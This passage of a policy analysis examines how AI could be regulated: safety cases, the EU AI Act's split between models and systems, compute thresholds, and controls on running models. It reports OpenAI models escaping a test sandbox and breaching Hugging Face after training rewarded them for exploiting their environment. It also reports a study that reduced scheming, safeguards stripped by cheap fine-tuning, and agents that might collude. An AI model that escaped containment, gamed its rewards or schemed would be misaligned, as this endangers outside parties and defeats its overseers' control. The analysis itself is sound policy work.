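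Feakins and colleagues are right that release is too late to start addressing safety, especially if a model can do harm during development. But their remedy depends on knowing which decisions make a model safe. AI developers know much less about how the choice of training data affects a model's behavior than aircraft engineers know about how the shape of a wing affects its lift. One of the better results they cite is from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. A training method reduced scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. That is a big improvement, but a 1 percent failure rate would be far too high for anything critical in an aircraft.

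Other critics, such as the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, doubt the whole approach. Greenblatt argues that writing safety cases encourages bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues see this as the familiar problem of "paper safety", in which a company writes a document to justify what it has already decided. They think a company would avoid this by preparing a proper safety case, which involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. The worthless safety case for the Nimrod aircraft suggests that even established industries don't always avoid paper safety.

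Even an honest safety case may not justify much confidence. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of the cyberattack argument in which all seven parts had to be true. If the parts are independent and each is 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all seven are true is 0.95⁷, or about 70 percent. To be 95 percent confident in the whole fragment, a developer needs about 99.3 percent confidence in each part. An argument with 100 such parts would need 99.95 percent in each. Several separate arguments for the same claim could make high confidence easier to reach, but Barrett and colleagues don't know whether any practical method could provide the confidence that catastrophic risks require.

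They also tried using language models in place of a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, though not necessarily more accurate. Frontier AI had no equivalent of DO-178C, so each company had to decide for itself when it had done enough.

Europe has started to specify who should make that decision. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, providers must say who oversees risks, who owns them, who helps manage and monitor them, and who provides independent assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) links these duties to good practice in other safety-critical industries. This part of safety engineering is easy to transfer to AI because a company can name a risk owner without understanding its model's weights.

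### When the evidence is missing

Aviation regulators approve software without inspecting every line of it, so being unable to inspect all the code is not a good reason to give up on regulating AI. But they can do this only because the company gives them other evidence, much of which the developer of a general-purpose model can't yet produce. Aircraft makers also have decades of experience with similar designs, while AI companies often replace their models within months.

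When companies proposed neural networks for aircraft, Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, kept its standards for the most dangerous functions and declined to accept machine learning in them until the methods improve. Developers sometimes cite aviation as proof that AI can be regulated, but if regulators treated AGI the same way, they would refuse to approve any use that could end in catastrophe.

AI companies could object that refusing to approve a capable model might deprive people of cures for diseases or ways to prevent accidents. Aviation regulators have an easier choice because aircraft already fly safely without neural networks in critical functions. It may also be possible to contain a model without fully understanding it, much as a protection system contains a nuclear reactor. A model that runs only on its developer's servers can be shut down, as a reactor can. But nobody can detect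 deception, or tell whether a request is part of a fraud, as reliably as a gauge measures pressure in a reactor.

Regulators could still approve narrower uses, with known users and a person who can overrule the model. Collins began with an altitude recommendation that pilots were free to ignore, and could apply what it learned to more demanding functions. Developers of general-purpose models have mostly released them for almost any use and learned afterwards how people used them.

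## Whether an AI system is a definite enough thing to regulate

Before a regulator can approve an AI product for a narrow use, it has to decide what it is approving. Collins's altitude adviser is one small network in one cockpit. A hiring tool or a medical chatbot may combine weights from one company with instructions, documents, tools and filters from several others, and any of these companies can change its part without telling the rest. Regulating the whole system is an attractive alternative to regulating its code only if people can tell where the system ends and who is responsible for it.

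### Where the model stops and the system starts

This boundary matters in the European Union because the AI Act of 2024 gives different duties to providers of general-purpose AI models and providers of AI systems. According to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. It also defines a general-purpose AI model as an AI model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, but it doesn't define "AI model".

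Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, looked for a better definition elsewhere. They screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and searched more than 80 documents from governments, standards bodies and other organisations. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models. A company may not know when modifying a model makes it the model's provider because of the gap in the Act, according to the paper's conference abstract.

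Most official definitions of an AI system come from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In the textbook, a model is a representation of the world. A robot might use one to predict that food is going off inside a closed fridge, while another part of the robot decides what to do. The OECD used "model" in roughly this way in 2019. By 2024 it also used the word for a core component that produces a system's outputs, including one that chooses the system's actions. The later meaning suits a chatbot better, but the OECD kept the earlier one too. It deliberately left questions of liability to others. That was reasonable for voluntary principles, but the EU adapted the OECD's wording for a law that has to settle who has which legal duties.

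Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as only its trained weights and their architecture, meaning the exact calculations that use the weights. They define a system as one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these to any other parts. A store of documents that the model can search is therefore part of the system but not the model, as are the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, known as a system prompt. An adapter consists of trained weights, so it is part of the model even if another firm trained it.

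Filters are harder to classify. One that searches for banned words has no trained weights, so it belongs to the system. But many filters are small neural networks. Sun and colleagues count these as part of the model "in some cases", yet when they discuss EU law they treat output filters as parts of the system. They also treat several sets of trained weights as one model if the sets work together to produce a single result and cannot produce it separately. By that rule, it makes more sense to call a trained filter a second model within the same system, because it can check text from any source.

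Companies' labels do not reliably distinguish a model from a system. OpenAI and Anthropic used to publish "model cards" and now publish "system cards", while Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes filters added to the product. Sun and colleagues argue that a company that sells a model bundled with filters should still have a model provider's duties, whatever it calls the bundle.

### Three disputes

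In September 2025 a court in Shanghai convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had built the app on another company's language model, and they argued that the model could already write sexually explicit text. The court looked instead at how they had changed the system prompt, configured the safety limits and designed the conversations, and concluded that they had shaped the chatbot to encourage explicit exchanges. The developers have appealed. Their defence would have been much stronger if the model had written such text in every app that used it.

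Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, objecting among other things that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train the underlying model. OpenAI restored the service after giving users more information and more control over their data, but it did not say publicly whether it had removed personal data from the earlier training. The order applied to the service, but part of the problem was in the model's weights. OpenAI controlled both, but if it had licensed the model from another firm, the order would have gone to a company that could not retrain it.

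Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, had collected more than 50 billion pictures of faces by 2024, mostly from websites. It converted them into lists of numbers that its software could compare with a new photograph. A US settlement barred the company from giving most private customers access to this database but let it keep selling the recognition algorithm separately. Regulators in the EU, Canada and Australia decided that the lists of numbers were themselves biometric data about identifiable people, and Clearview can no longer operate there.

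Everyone in these disputes accepted that the product was an AI system, but they disagreed about which part had caused the problem or which part a remedy should cover. Sun and colleagues accept that their definitions would not settle legal questions like these, though they would clarify what each side was talking about. The Shanghai court reached a verdict without an agreed definition of a model because it could examine what the developers had done. But companies that have to comply with a rule before anything goes wrong need to know how it classifies them.

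### One model and four firms

Suppose a developer called Alder trains a language model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations and publishes the weights for anyone to use free of charge. Birch fine-tunes the model, using 10²¹ operations to train it further on a smaller, specialised set of data, in this case records of past hiring decisions. Cedar adds a store of job descriptions and a scaffold that reads applications and ranks candidates, then sells the product to employers. Dogwood adds a filter that removes remarks about age or health and supplies this version to a hotel chain.

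| Firm | What it does | What changes | Position under EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Trains the model and publishes the weights | It creates the model | Model provider, with reduced duties because the model is open |
| Birch | Fine-tunes the model | The model | Not a model provider, because it used too little compute |
| Cedar | Adds a document store and a scaffold | The system, which it creates | Provider of a high-risk AI system |
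| Dogwood | Adds an output filter | The system | Provider of a high-risk system only if the change is "substantial" |

The duties of Alder and Birch depend on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Alder used enough compute for its model to count as general-purpose, but not enough for the Commission to presume that the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers specific to the most advanced models. Alder must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Because its model is free and open, Alder does not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for firms like Cedar.

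Birch would normally become a provider only if it used more than a third of the compute that Alder used to train the original model. That threshold is 10²⁴ operations, a thousand times what Birch used. Even then, Birch's paperwork would cover only its own changes and the data it added. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and the guidelines say that few modifications may currently be large enough.

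The Commission chose a fraction because a fixed number would have been unfair to people who adapt large models. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of data, so a model ten times the size takes about ten times the compute to train on the same data.

But a modifier may neither know nor be able to estimate how much compute the original developer used. In that case the threshold for a model like Alder's is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². Oddly, Birch would then be a provider if it used 10²³ operations, even though the same work would be far below the threshold of 10²⁴ that would apply if it knew Alder's total.

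Compute is also a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, describes an experiment with a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. The model refused a request for help in obtaining the 1918 influenza virus for release, but answered it after researchers spent about $200 on fine-tuning to remove its safeguards. If cost is a fair guide to compute, the fine-tuning used one part in 25,000 of the compute used in the original training, and would have needed more than 8,000 times as much to reach the Commission's threshold.

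Sun and colleagues raise the same doubt, noting that a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour greatly while a lot of it may change less. The Commission reasons that a modification above the threshold will probably change the model significantly. That may well be true, but a modification below the threshold could do so too.

So nobody in this example has a duty to examine Birch's version as a model. But because software that sorts job applications is on the EU's list of high-risk uses, Cedar must manage the risks of the whole product, including any that Birch introduced. This may be difficult, since Alder owes Cedar no documentation. If Cedar had used Birch's model to write birthday verses instead, it would have had none of these high-risk duties.

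The rules for high-risk systems were also late and will now apply from December 2027, according to Botmonster Tech's *EU AI Act rules and deadlines for developers in 2026* (2026). The rules for models are already in force. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

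Under the guidelines, whether a model counts as new after a change depends partly on who makes the change, which is a more useful idea than the one-third threshold. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the main training run as part of one lifecycle, so if Alder had done the fine-tuning itself, the result would have counted as the same model, however much compute it used. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the Commission suggests asking who controls the weights. If Alder clearly forbids anyone to use its model in the EU and Cedar does so anyway, Cedar becomes the provider of the model as well as the system.

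### What a finished model gains from its surroundings

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, has long argued that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its separate components. An accident can happen even when every component does what its designers specified, as the MCAS flight-control software did in the two 737 MAX crashes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this idea to AI in 2024. They pointed out that a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the person who asked for it works in marketing or wants to steal passwords. More testing of the model cannot reveal this, because the difference between the two cases lies outside the model.

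A model's surroundings also affect what it can do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that testing a model before release reveals less and less of what people will later achieve with it. They describe three ways a finished model can become more capable without any improvement in the base model.

The first is to use more inference compute, the arithmetic that a trained model does for each task. Suppose a model finds a certain kind of software flaw in only 1 percent of attempts, and a separate program can check whether each attempt has worked. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. A tester who made only ten attempts would probably see no successes. Goemans and colleagues give the example of Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion weights, which matched larger ones such as OpenAI's o3-mini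 by repeatedly combining its own answers. They also give the example of DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

A better scaffold can also help. Google's Big Sleep, an agent that gives a language model a debugger and a tool for browsing code, was the first of its kind to find a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and used it for espionage. Scaffolds like these take skill and some computing power to develop, but they cost far less than training a frontier model, and anyone who learns how they are built can copy them freely.

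A government or company may also have information that the model's testers never had, such as a secret list of software flaws or unpublished data about dangerous pathogens. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. They admit that the gain from secret data is very hard to estimate.

One objection is that the base model still limits what a system can do. Big Sleep and most other impressive examples used models at or near the frontier, so a regulator who controlled those models would have controlled the systems too. Goemans and colleagues reply that cheap models keep improving. More people can then use a good scaffold to reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the best systems still depend on the best models.

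Both points are right, and together they support regulating systems as well as models, as Goemans and colleagues recommend. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, a developer that might welcome other firms sharing its regulatory burden, but they do not ask for weaker rules on models.

They also suggest a more practical test. A developer can't determine the most that anyone will ever do with its model, but it can test what a person with a given budget could get the model to do in a given time. A regulator could specify the budget and the time. The results would go out of date as scaffolds improved, so the developer would have to repeat the test after release.

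### Systems that are numerous, changeable and connected

Companies and individuals build so many language-learning apps, legal assistants and customer-service agents on the same few models that a regulator could not realistically examine every AI system. Goemans and colleagues don't think most of these products need frontier safety checks, because they add nothing significant to the underlying model's capabilities. The researchers would concentrate on the exceptions, such as a coding assistant that is much more capable than the model inside it, but they concede that the firms responsible for these are hard to identify among so many others. A regulator could start with products for cybersecurity, programming and AI research, where a gain in capability would be most worrying.

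Systems also change quickly. A company can rewrite a system prompt in a minute, and the model's supplier may replace the model the same day. Even a small change can matter, since one sentence in the prompt can undo a restriction that took months to train. Aircraft companies also have to recheck their software after changing it, but they change it far less often. A maker of AI products could automate some of its tests and run them after every change, which would catch a restriction that had stopped working if one of the tests covered it.

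Separate systems can also merge, which is a more serious problem. Suppose a traveller's AI assistant asks an airline's agent to change a flight, and the airline's agent asks a bank's agent to move the money. Three firms built these agents on three different models. For a few seconds the agents work as one system that nobody designed or tested, and that system no longer exists by the time an inspector arrives. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the tools an agent uses are part of its system, and it is even less clear whether another company's agent is.

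Goemans and colleagues warn that agents may fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude, and that tests of a single model cannot reveal these problems. If many agents trade in the same financial market, one agent's mistake could set off a chain of others, even if each firm could show that its own product had passed every test.

### Dangers that arise before a sale

Product rules usually apply once a company offers something to customers. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that a model used only inside the company had "the broadest confirmed role" in the incident. OpenAI (2026) had described this model as a research prototype that it never intended to release.

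OpenAI had some warning before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, its staff saw that models under test were reaching the open internet from the environment meant to contain them, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. The Next Web reports this in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* and adds that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model.

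It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the European Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a service for others, or that affects people's rights. A laboratory that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its public chatbot might be covered, while one that uses the model only for experiments might not. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four ways to read the Act as covering internal use and examines the objections, including one based on a complicated exception for scientific research.

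The Hugging Face incident shows that rules tied to a sale come too late. Critics could cite it against all system-level rules, but OpenAI had already built a system when the trouble started. It had given models tools and tasks and placed them in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The failure of that environment was as much a part of the accident as anything in the models' weights.

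### Whether to regulate only uses

Some people would regulate only what people do with AI, not the models or systems themselves. The same model can help write a thank-you letter or a ransom note, and its developer can't know which customers will ask for. A rule about hiring or lending applies to a definite activity, and officials who already supervise that activity can enforce it. They don't have to decide what counts as a model or change the rule when engineers invent a new kind of AI.

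The EU's rules for AI systems partly follow this approach. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, and a set of high-risk uses, such as marking exams and deciding who gets a loan. The Commission thinks most AI systems pose little or no risk. However, the ninth prohibition, which takes effect in December 2026, is partly a rule about what a system can produce. It covers systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, and allows officials to act against the maker of such an app as well as the person who uses it.

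Arbel and colleagues reply that many risks belong to the technology itself and arise wherever AI systems operate. They want "systemic regulation", meaning rules for AI as a technology, starting with research and development, in addition to rules for particular applications. An official who waits for a harmful use may be too late to control a system that people have already copied. Nobody can police every use of a model that anyone can download. People downloaded BERT, a popular language model, 38 million times in February 2024. Arbel and colleagues add that separate laws for each harm would leave gaps, and that nobody can foresee every harm in time to write a law about it.

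Not all of their examples support this conclusion. They argue that software that sorts people based on past decisions inevitably discriminates, but it affects nobody until an employer or lender uses it, and a rule about hiring or lending could address that use. They also say that capable AI inherently threatens jobs. That may be true, but an inspector who examines a model before release could do little about it except refuse approval.

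Their argument is strongest for a capable model that someone could misuse in secret, or one that causes harm while its developer is testing it. A ban on making biological weapons is a rule about use. Even if every country enforced it strictly, it might not reach someone who has already downloaded a model with no safeguards. A rule about use would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident either, because nobody had told the models to attack the company. Rules about use are therefore necessary but not sufficient.

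### Who controls the whole

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but people can argue about roller skates. These doubtful cases don't make the rule useless, because a park keeper can enforce it against cars without deciding about skates. "AI system" is vague in the same way. A chatbot that a company sells under its own name is a clear case, but a trained filter or another firm's agent may not be. The term passes the first of the four tests, that people can agree on what a rule covers, provided that the important cases are mostly clear and lawmakers say who decides the doubtful ones.

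A rule about the whole product also tracks danger better than a rule about the model alone, because it covers the scaffold, instructions and filters, any of which can make the same weights safer or more harmful. A rule that also covered how a hospital uses its chatbot would track danger better still, but it would do worse on the third test because officials would find it harder to check compliance before harm occurs. The obvious solution is to divide the work, so that the supplier tests the product for a stated use and the hospital makes sure its staff use it that way.

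The rule is weakest on the fourth test, which is how easily developers can escape it. A firm that wants to avoid being the provider of a system can sell the parts separately. Clearview could still sell its algorithm in the United States without the database. Cedar could sell employers a scaffold and tell them where to download Birch's weights. To prevent this, a rule could apply to whoever assembles the parts and runs them. The employer would then be responsible for the finished system, and would have a good reason to demand evidence from its suppliers or buy a complete product from someone willing to provide that evidence. This would not work against a person who assembles a system at home and tells nobody.

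System-level rules therefore make sense when some person or company can test, change and switch off the whole system. Sun and colleagues similarly say that the exact boundary between model and system matters less than being able to identify who is responsible for each duty. The traveller's assistant, the airline's agent and the bank's agent have no common owner, so requiring a licence for the combination would make no sense. Officials can still set rules for each firm. Goemans and colleagues mention unique identifiers for agents, limits on what they may access, and common rules for how they communicate. The bank, for example, could refuse to move money for an agent it cannot identify.

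Published weights are another case with no single owner. Alder gives up control of its model when it publishes the weights, and thousands of people may then build systems that Alder never hears about. Any check meant to cover all of those systems must happen before publication, so it must be a check on the model. A system-level rule cannot replace that check, though it can catch what Birch and Cedar do later.

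In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, OpenAI controlled the models, the tests and the environment in which they ran. A law could have required it to show that the environment was secure before testing began, and to stop the tests when its staff saw models reaching the internet. Officials could have applied such a rule without deciding what counted as part of the model or waiting for OpenAI to sell anything.

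## Training compute as a measurable substitute

To check a model before its developer publishes the weights, officials need to know about it in advance. They can't follow every experiment in every laboratory, so they need a criterion that identifies a few projects early. Officials in the European Union and the United States chose training compute.

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips well in advance. Measuring compute means counting multiplications, which doesn't require agreement on what intelligence is. The chips are also expensive physical objects, and few companies have enough of them to train a frontier model. Cloud companies that rent them out have their own records of who used how many and for how long. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal that the US government require these companies to verify the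 identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks verify the identity of their customers.

Officials can therefore check training compute early, but how well it tracks the danger is much less certain.

### Six operations per weight per token

Regulators count compute in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. When a language model processes a token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per weight. If a model has P weights and its developer trains it on D tokens, the total is about

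C ≈ 6 × P × D.

The European Commission gives this formula and a second, hardware-based method in its guidelines on general-purpose models. For the second, a developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reach in practice. In one of the Commission's examples, a chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and reaches half of it. The table applies both methods to two invented models.

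| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 billion | 400 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Calculation | 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) |
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Time on 10,000 chips | About 15 days | About 83 days |
| Above the EU's line of 10²⁵? | No | Yes |

A single chip would need about 2,300 years to train the larger model. An official can also use one method to check the other. If a developer declared 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations but had rented 10,000 chips for 83 days, the declared training would account for only about 15 of those days, and the official would have good reason to ask how the chips were used for the other 68.

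The formula works for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many recent models are sparse and use only some of their weights for each token, so multiplying by the total number of weights would overstate their training compute.

A rule that ranks models by training compute can order them differently from one that counts only weights. One of the Commission's examples, a language model with 600 million weights, took 1.3 × 10²³ operations to train. Another had more than six times as many weights but took only 7.5 × 10²² operations, because its developer trained it on far less text.

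Developers may use any estimation method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent. This margin of error doesn't affect the larger model in the table, which is above the threshold even if the true figure is 30 percent lower. But a developer who honestly estimates 9 × 10²⁴ may have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

### Two thresholds in European law

The EU uses the lower of its two compute thresholds, 10²³ operations, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The model must also be able to produce language, or to turn text into images or video. The Commission considered it impossible to list every task such a model must be able to do, so it chose an amount of compute typical for a model with a billion weights trained on a lot of data.

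This threshold is only a guide. A developer might use 10²⁴ operations to train a model that can only turn speech into text. That model produces language and is well over the threshold, but the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose. A model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if it does many different things well.

The higher threshold, 10²⁵, is in the AI Act itself. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and so poses systemic risk. The provider of the larger model in the table would have to test it, including by having people try to make it misbehave. The provider would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Publishing the weights free of charge reduces a provider's duties for smaller models,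 but would not reduce these duties.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the higher threshold. Developers plan their use of chips in advance, so the notification may come before training begins. It gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how the provider worked it out.

The provider can contest the presumption in the same notification. It must show, for example with benchmark results or forecasts based on smaller versions, that the model will not match the most advanced ones. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. It does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe, because the law already requires safeguards for such models. The duties continue to apply while the Commission reviews the case. If the provider wins, it must notify the Commission again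 if the facts change substantially.

This procedure makes the threshold less rigid than it looks. The number stays fixed until somebody amends it, but "the most advanced models" improve every year. A provider whose model used 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations might have had no chance of rebutting the presumption when that was near the frontier, but a fairly good chance once the leading models had moved well ahead.

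The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It says this is meant for models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced ones. A provider that disagrees with the designation can ask for a reassessment after six months.

### What changed in 2026

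The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to the National Law Review, the amendment that postponed the rules for high-risk systems did not delay those for general-purpose models.

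The higher threshold did not change, although many people had asked for a new one. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission can revise the number without a new vote on the whole Act, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year. In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, and that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the following months. Ansari listed 10²⁵ as the figure in force in September.

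### What counts as training

Calculating training compute is simple once everyone agrees which operations to include. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists several cases in which people might disagree. The Commission's guidelines, published eleven days after the paper, settle some of these cases for Europe.

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which other models have written. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, because generation doesn't adjust the weights. Generating a trillion tokens of training data with the larger model in the table would take 8 × 10²³ operations, or 8 percent of the higher threshold. The European Commission counts this compute if the data are private, including compute spent on text that the developer discarded. It doesn't count compute used to generate publicly available synthetic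 data, because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public text.

Failed work is harder to classify. A training run may crash and restart from a saved copy, so the chips repeat some of the work. A developer may also apply a new technique that turns out not to help. The Commission's general rule is to count compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission excludes discarded experiments with synthetic data but does not mention restarts. Work lost in a crash presumably doesn't count under the general rule. A technique that changed the weights without improving the model probably does, because the Commission also wants providers to include all compute that directly updates the weights.

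Models may one day keep learning while people use them, which raises the question of whether all the compute used to run a model should count as training. Suppose a company serves a trillion tokens a day from the smaller model in the table, which takes 1.4 × 10²³ operations. If those operations counted, the model would cross the higher threshold in less than four weeks because it was popular. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law might have to distinguish between the dense updates of the original training and the sparser ones that come later, though the boundary may not be clear in practice.

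Compute thresholds are hardest to apply when one model is used to develop another. Suppose a developer uses a model above the threshold to find a much more efficient design, then trains a new model with that design and stays below the threshold. The new model depends heavily on the old one, but it is unclear whether it should have the same legal status, especially if people also contributed to the discovery. The same question arises if the new model is then used to find another design.

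The Commission's guidelines exclude compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as research into better training methods. They were written for laboratories where people did the research. Claude now leads some of the research at Anthropic, and it is unclear whether the exclusion covers lessons that no human learned. Counting this compute would also be difficult, because someone would have to decide how much of a research programme's compute to attribute to each later model.

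Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that each of these questions has many possible answers, that the answers will be very technical, and that different American states may choose different ones. Companies would then have an incentive to argue for the smallest total, and officials would have to audit the calculation, using time they could have spent on the model's safety. The Commission has shown that a regulator can at least write the answers down. Even so, a single model can have two official totals in Europe, because the compute used to generate private synthetic data counts towards the higher threshold but not the lower one, which includes only operations that directly update the weights.

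### Reasoning models

Developers once spent about 99 percent of a model's training compute on teaching it to predict the next token. Lawmakers could reasonably assume that a model with more of this training would be more capable. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. The training used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. o1 did much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan report estimates that this later stage of training now takes 10 to 20 percent of total training compute.

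OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that was better than many frontier models at mathematics and programming. OpenAI did not publish its training compute, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly below 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a California bill that the state's governor vetoed that month. Its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects a few months later. A threshold designed to cover the next generation of powerful models would probably have missed both small models.

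Reasoning models also tend to do better on many tasks when they can write more steps. The smaller model in the table would need about 7 × 10¹³ operations for an answer of 500 tokens. If it first wrote 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it would need about a hundred times as many operations and might solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong. Its training compute would be the same in both cases.

Extra inference compute is now an ordinary feature of commercial products. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all count reasoning tokens separately, and that Google lets customers choose between four levels of reasoning for Gemini 3. So the capability of a finished model depends partly on a setting that each customer controls, which fits Goemans and colleagues' findings on inference compute.

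Ansari goes further and calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". He suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability which would otherwise take 10²⁶ operations of training may need only 10²⁴ if the model uses more compute on each task. Most of his evidence comes from other people's papers. Extra inference compute also cannot replace training entirely. Karpathy's name generator, for example, would not prove a theorem however long it ran. Training compute still limits what a model can do, but less tightly than it seemed to in 2023.

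A fixed threshold also becomes too broad as chips get cheaper, because ordinary models cross it and officials have to deal with many that are no longer near the frontier. No single threshold can exclude these models and still cover small reasoning models. Raising it would leave the small reasoning models even further below it, and lowering it would cover more of them but also a great many harmless models.

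### Rules for running a model

A regulator could respond by making rules about inference as well. Ansari surveyed only three sets of rules that use training compute and found that none attaches a duty to inference compute. They were the EU's AI Act, a British code that is not law, and an American executive order that the government has since revoked. Although the AI Act has no threshold for inference compute, it requires the provider of a model that has crossed the training threshold to keep assessing the model's risks for as long as it remains in use.

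Ansari then examined twenty ways of governing a model while it runs. Six monitor what is happening, seven verify that the monitoring is accurate, and seven limit what the model or its users can do.

| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | 15 | Counting tokens, identifying customers, limiting requests, filtering outputs, cutting off access |
| Within two or three years | 2 | Proof from secure hardware that a particular model produced an answer |
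| Needs five to ten years of research | 2 | Mathematical proof of the same thing without revealing the weights |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy used by each request |

In the first row, "deployable" means that at least one major company already has the underlying technology in production, usually for billing or to prevent abuse. It doesn't mean that a regulator could rely on the results. For example, companies can already report how a model did in a capability test, but an outsider has to trust that the report is honest and complete. The ratings themselves are rough, though they have some independent support: a second person rated seven of the twenty methods and agreed with Ansari on five.

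He also asked whom each method would work against. Thirteen of the twenty were adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources, and three against a user with the resources of a state. If a state was running the model itself, none was adequate and seventeen were useless. Nearly all the methods depend on the model's operator to keep honest records and apply the limits, so a dishonest operator can defeat them. They also don't work against someone who runs published weights at home.

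Rules about inference could therefore help most in overseeing the customers of a few large companies. A law might require those companies to identify who is using unusually large amounts of reasoning compute and to keep records that investigators can consult. Such records would have been relevant to the 2025 espionage operation that ran on Claude Code, because the attackers used the model through its developer.

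Rules on inference compute would have their own problems. Official monitoring of individual requests intrudes much further on privacy than a record of a training run, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. A compute threshold would also become outdated as models came to do the same work with fewer operations. And the number of requests is an unreliable sign of danger, since a bank's help desk may make a huge number and a dangerous task may need only a few.

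### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler propose using the compute threshold as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Officials would then evaluate those models and choose precautions based on what they find. Much of the criticism above instead treats the threshold as a measure of risk. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and they say regulators should not use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take.

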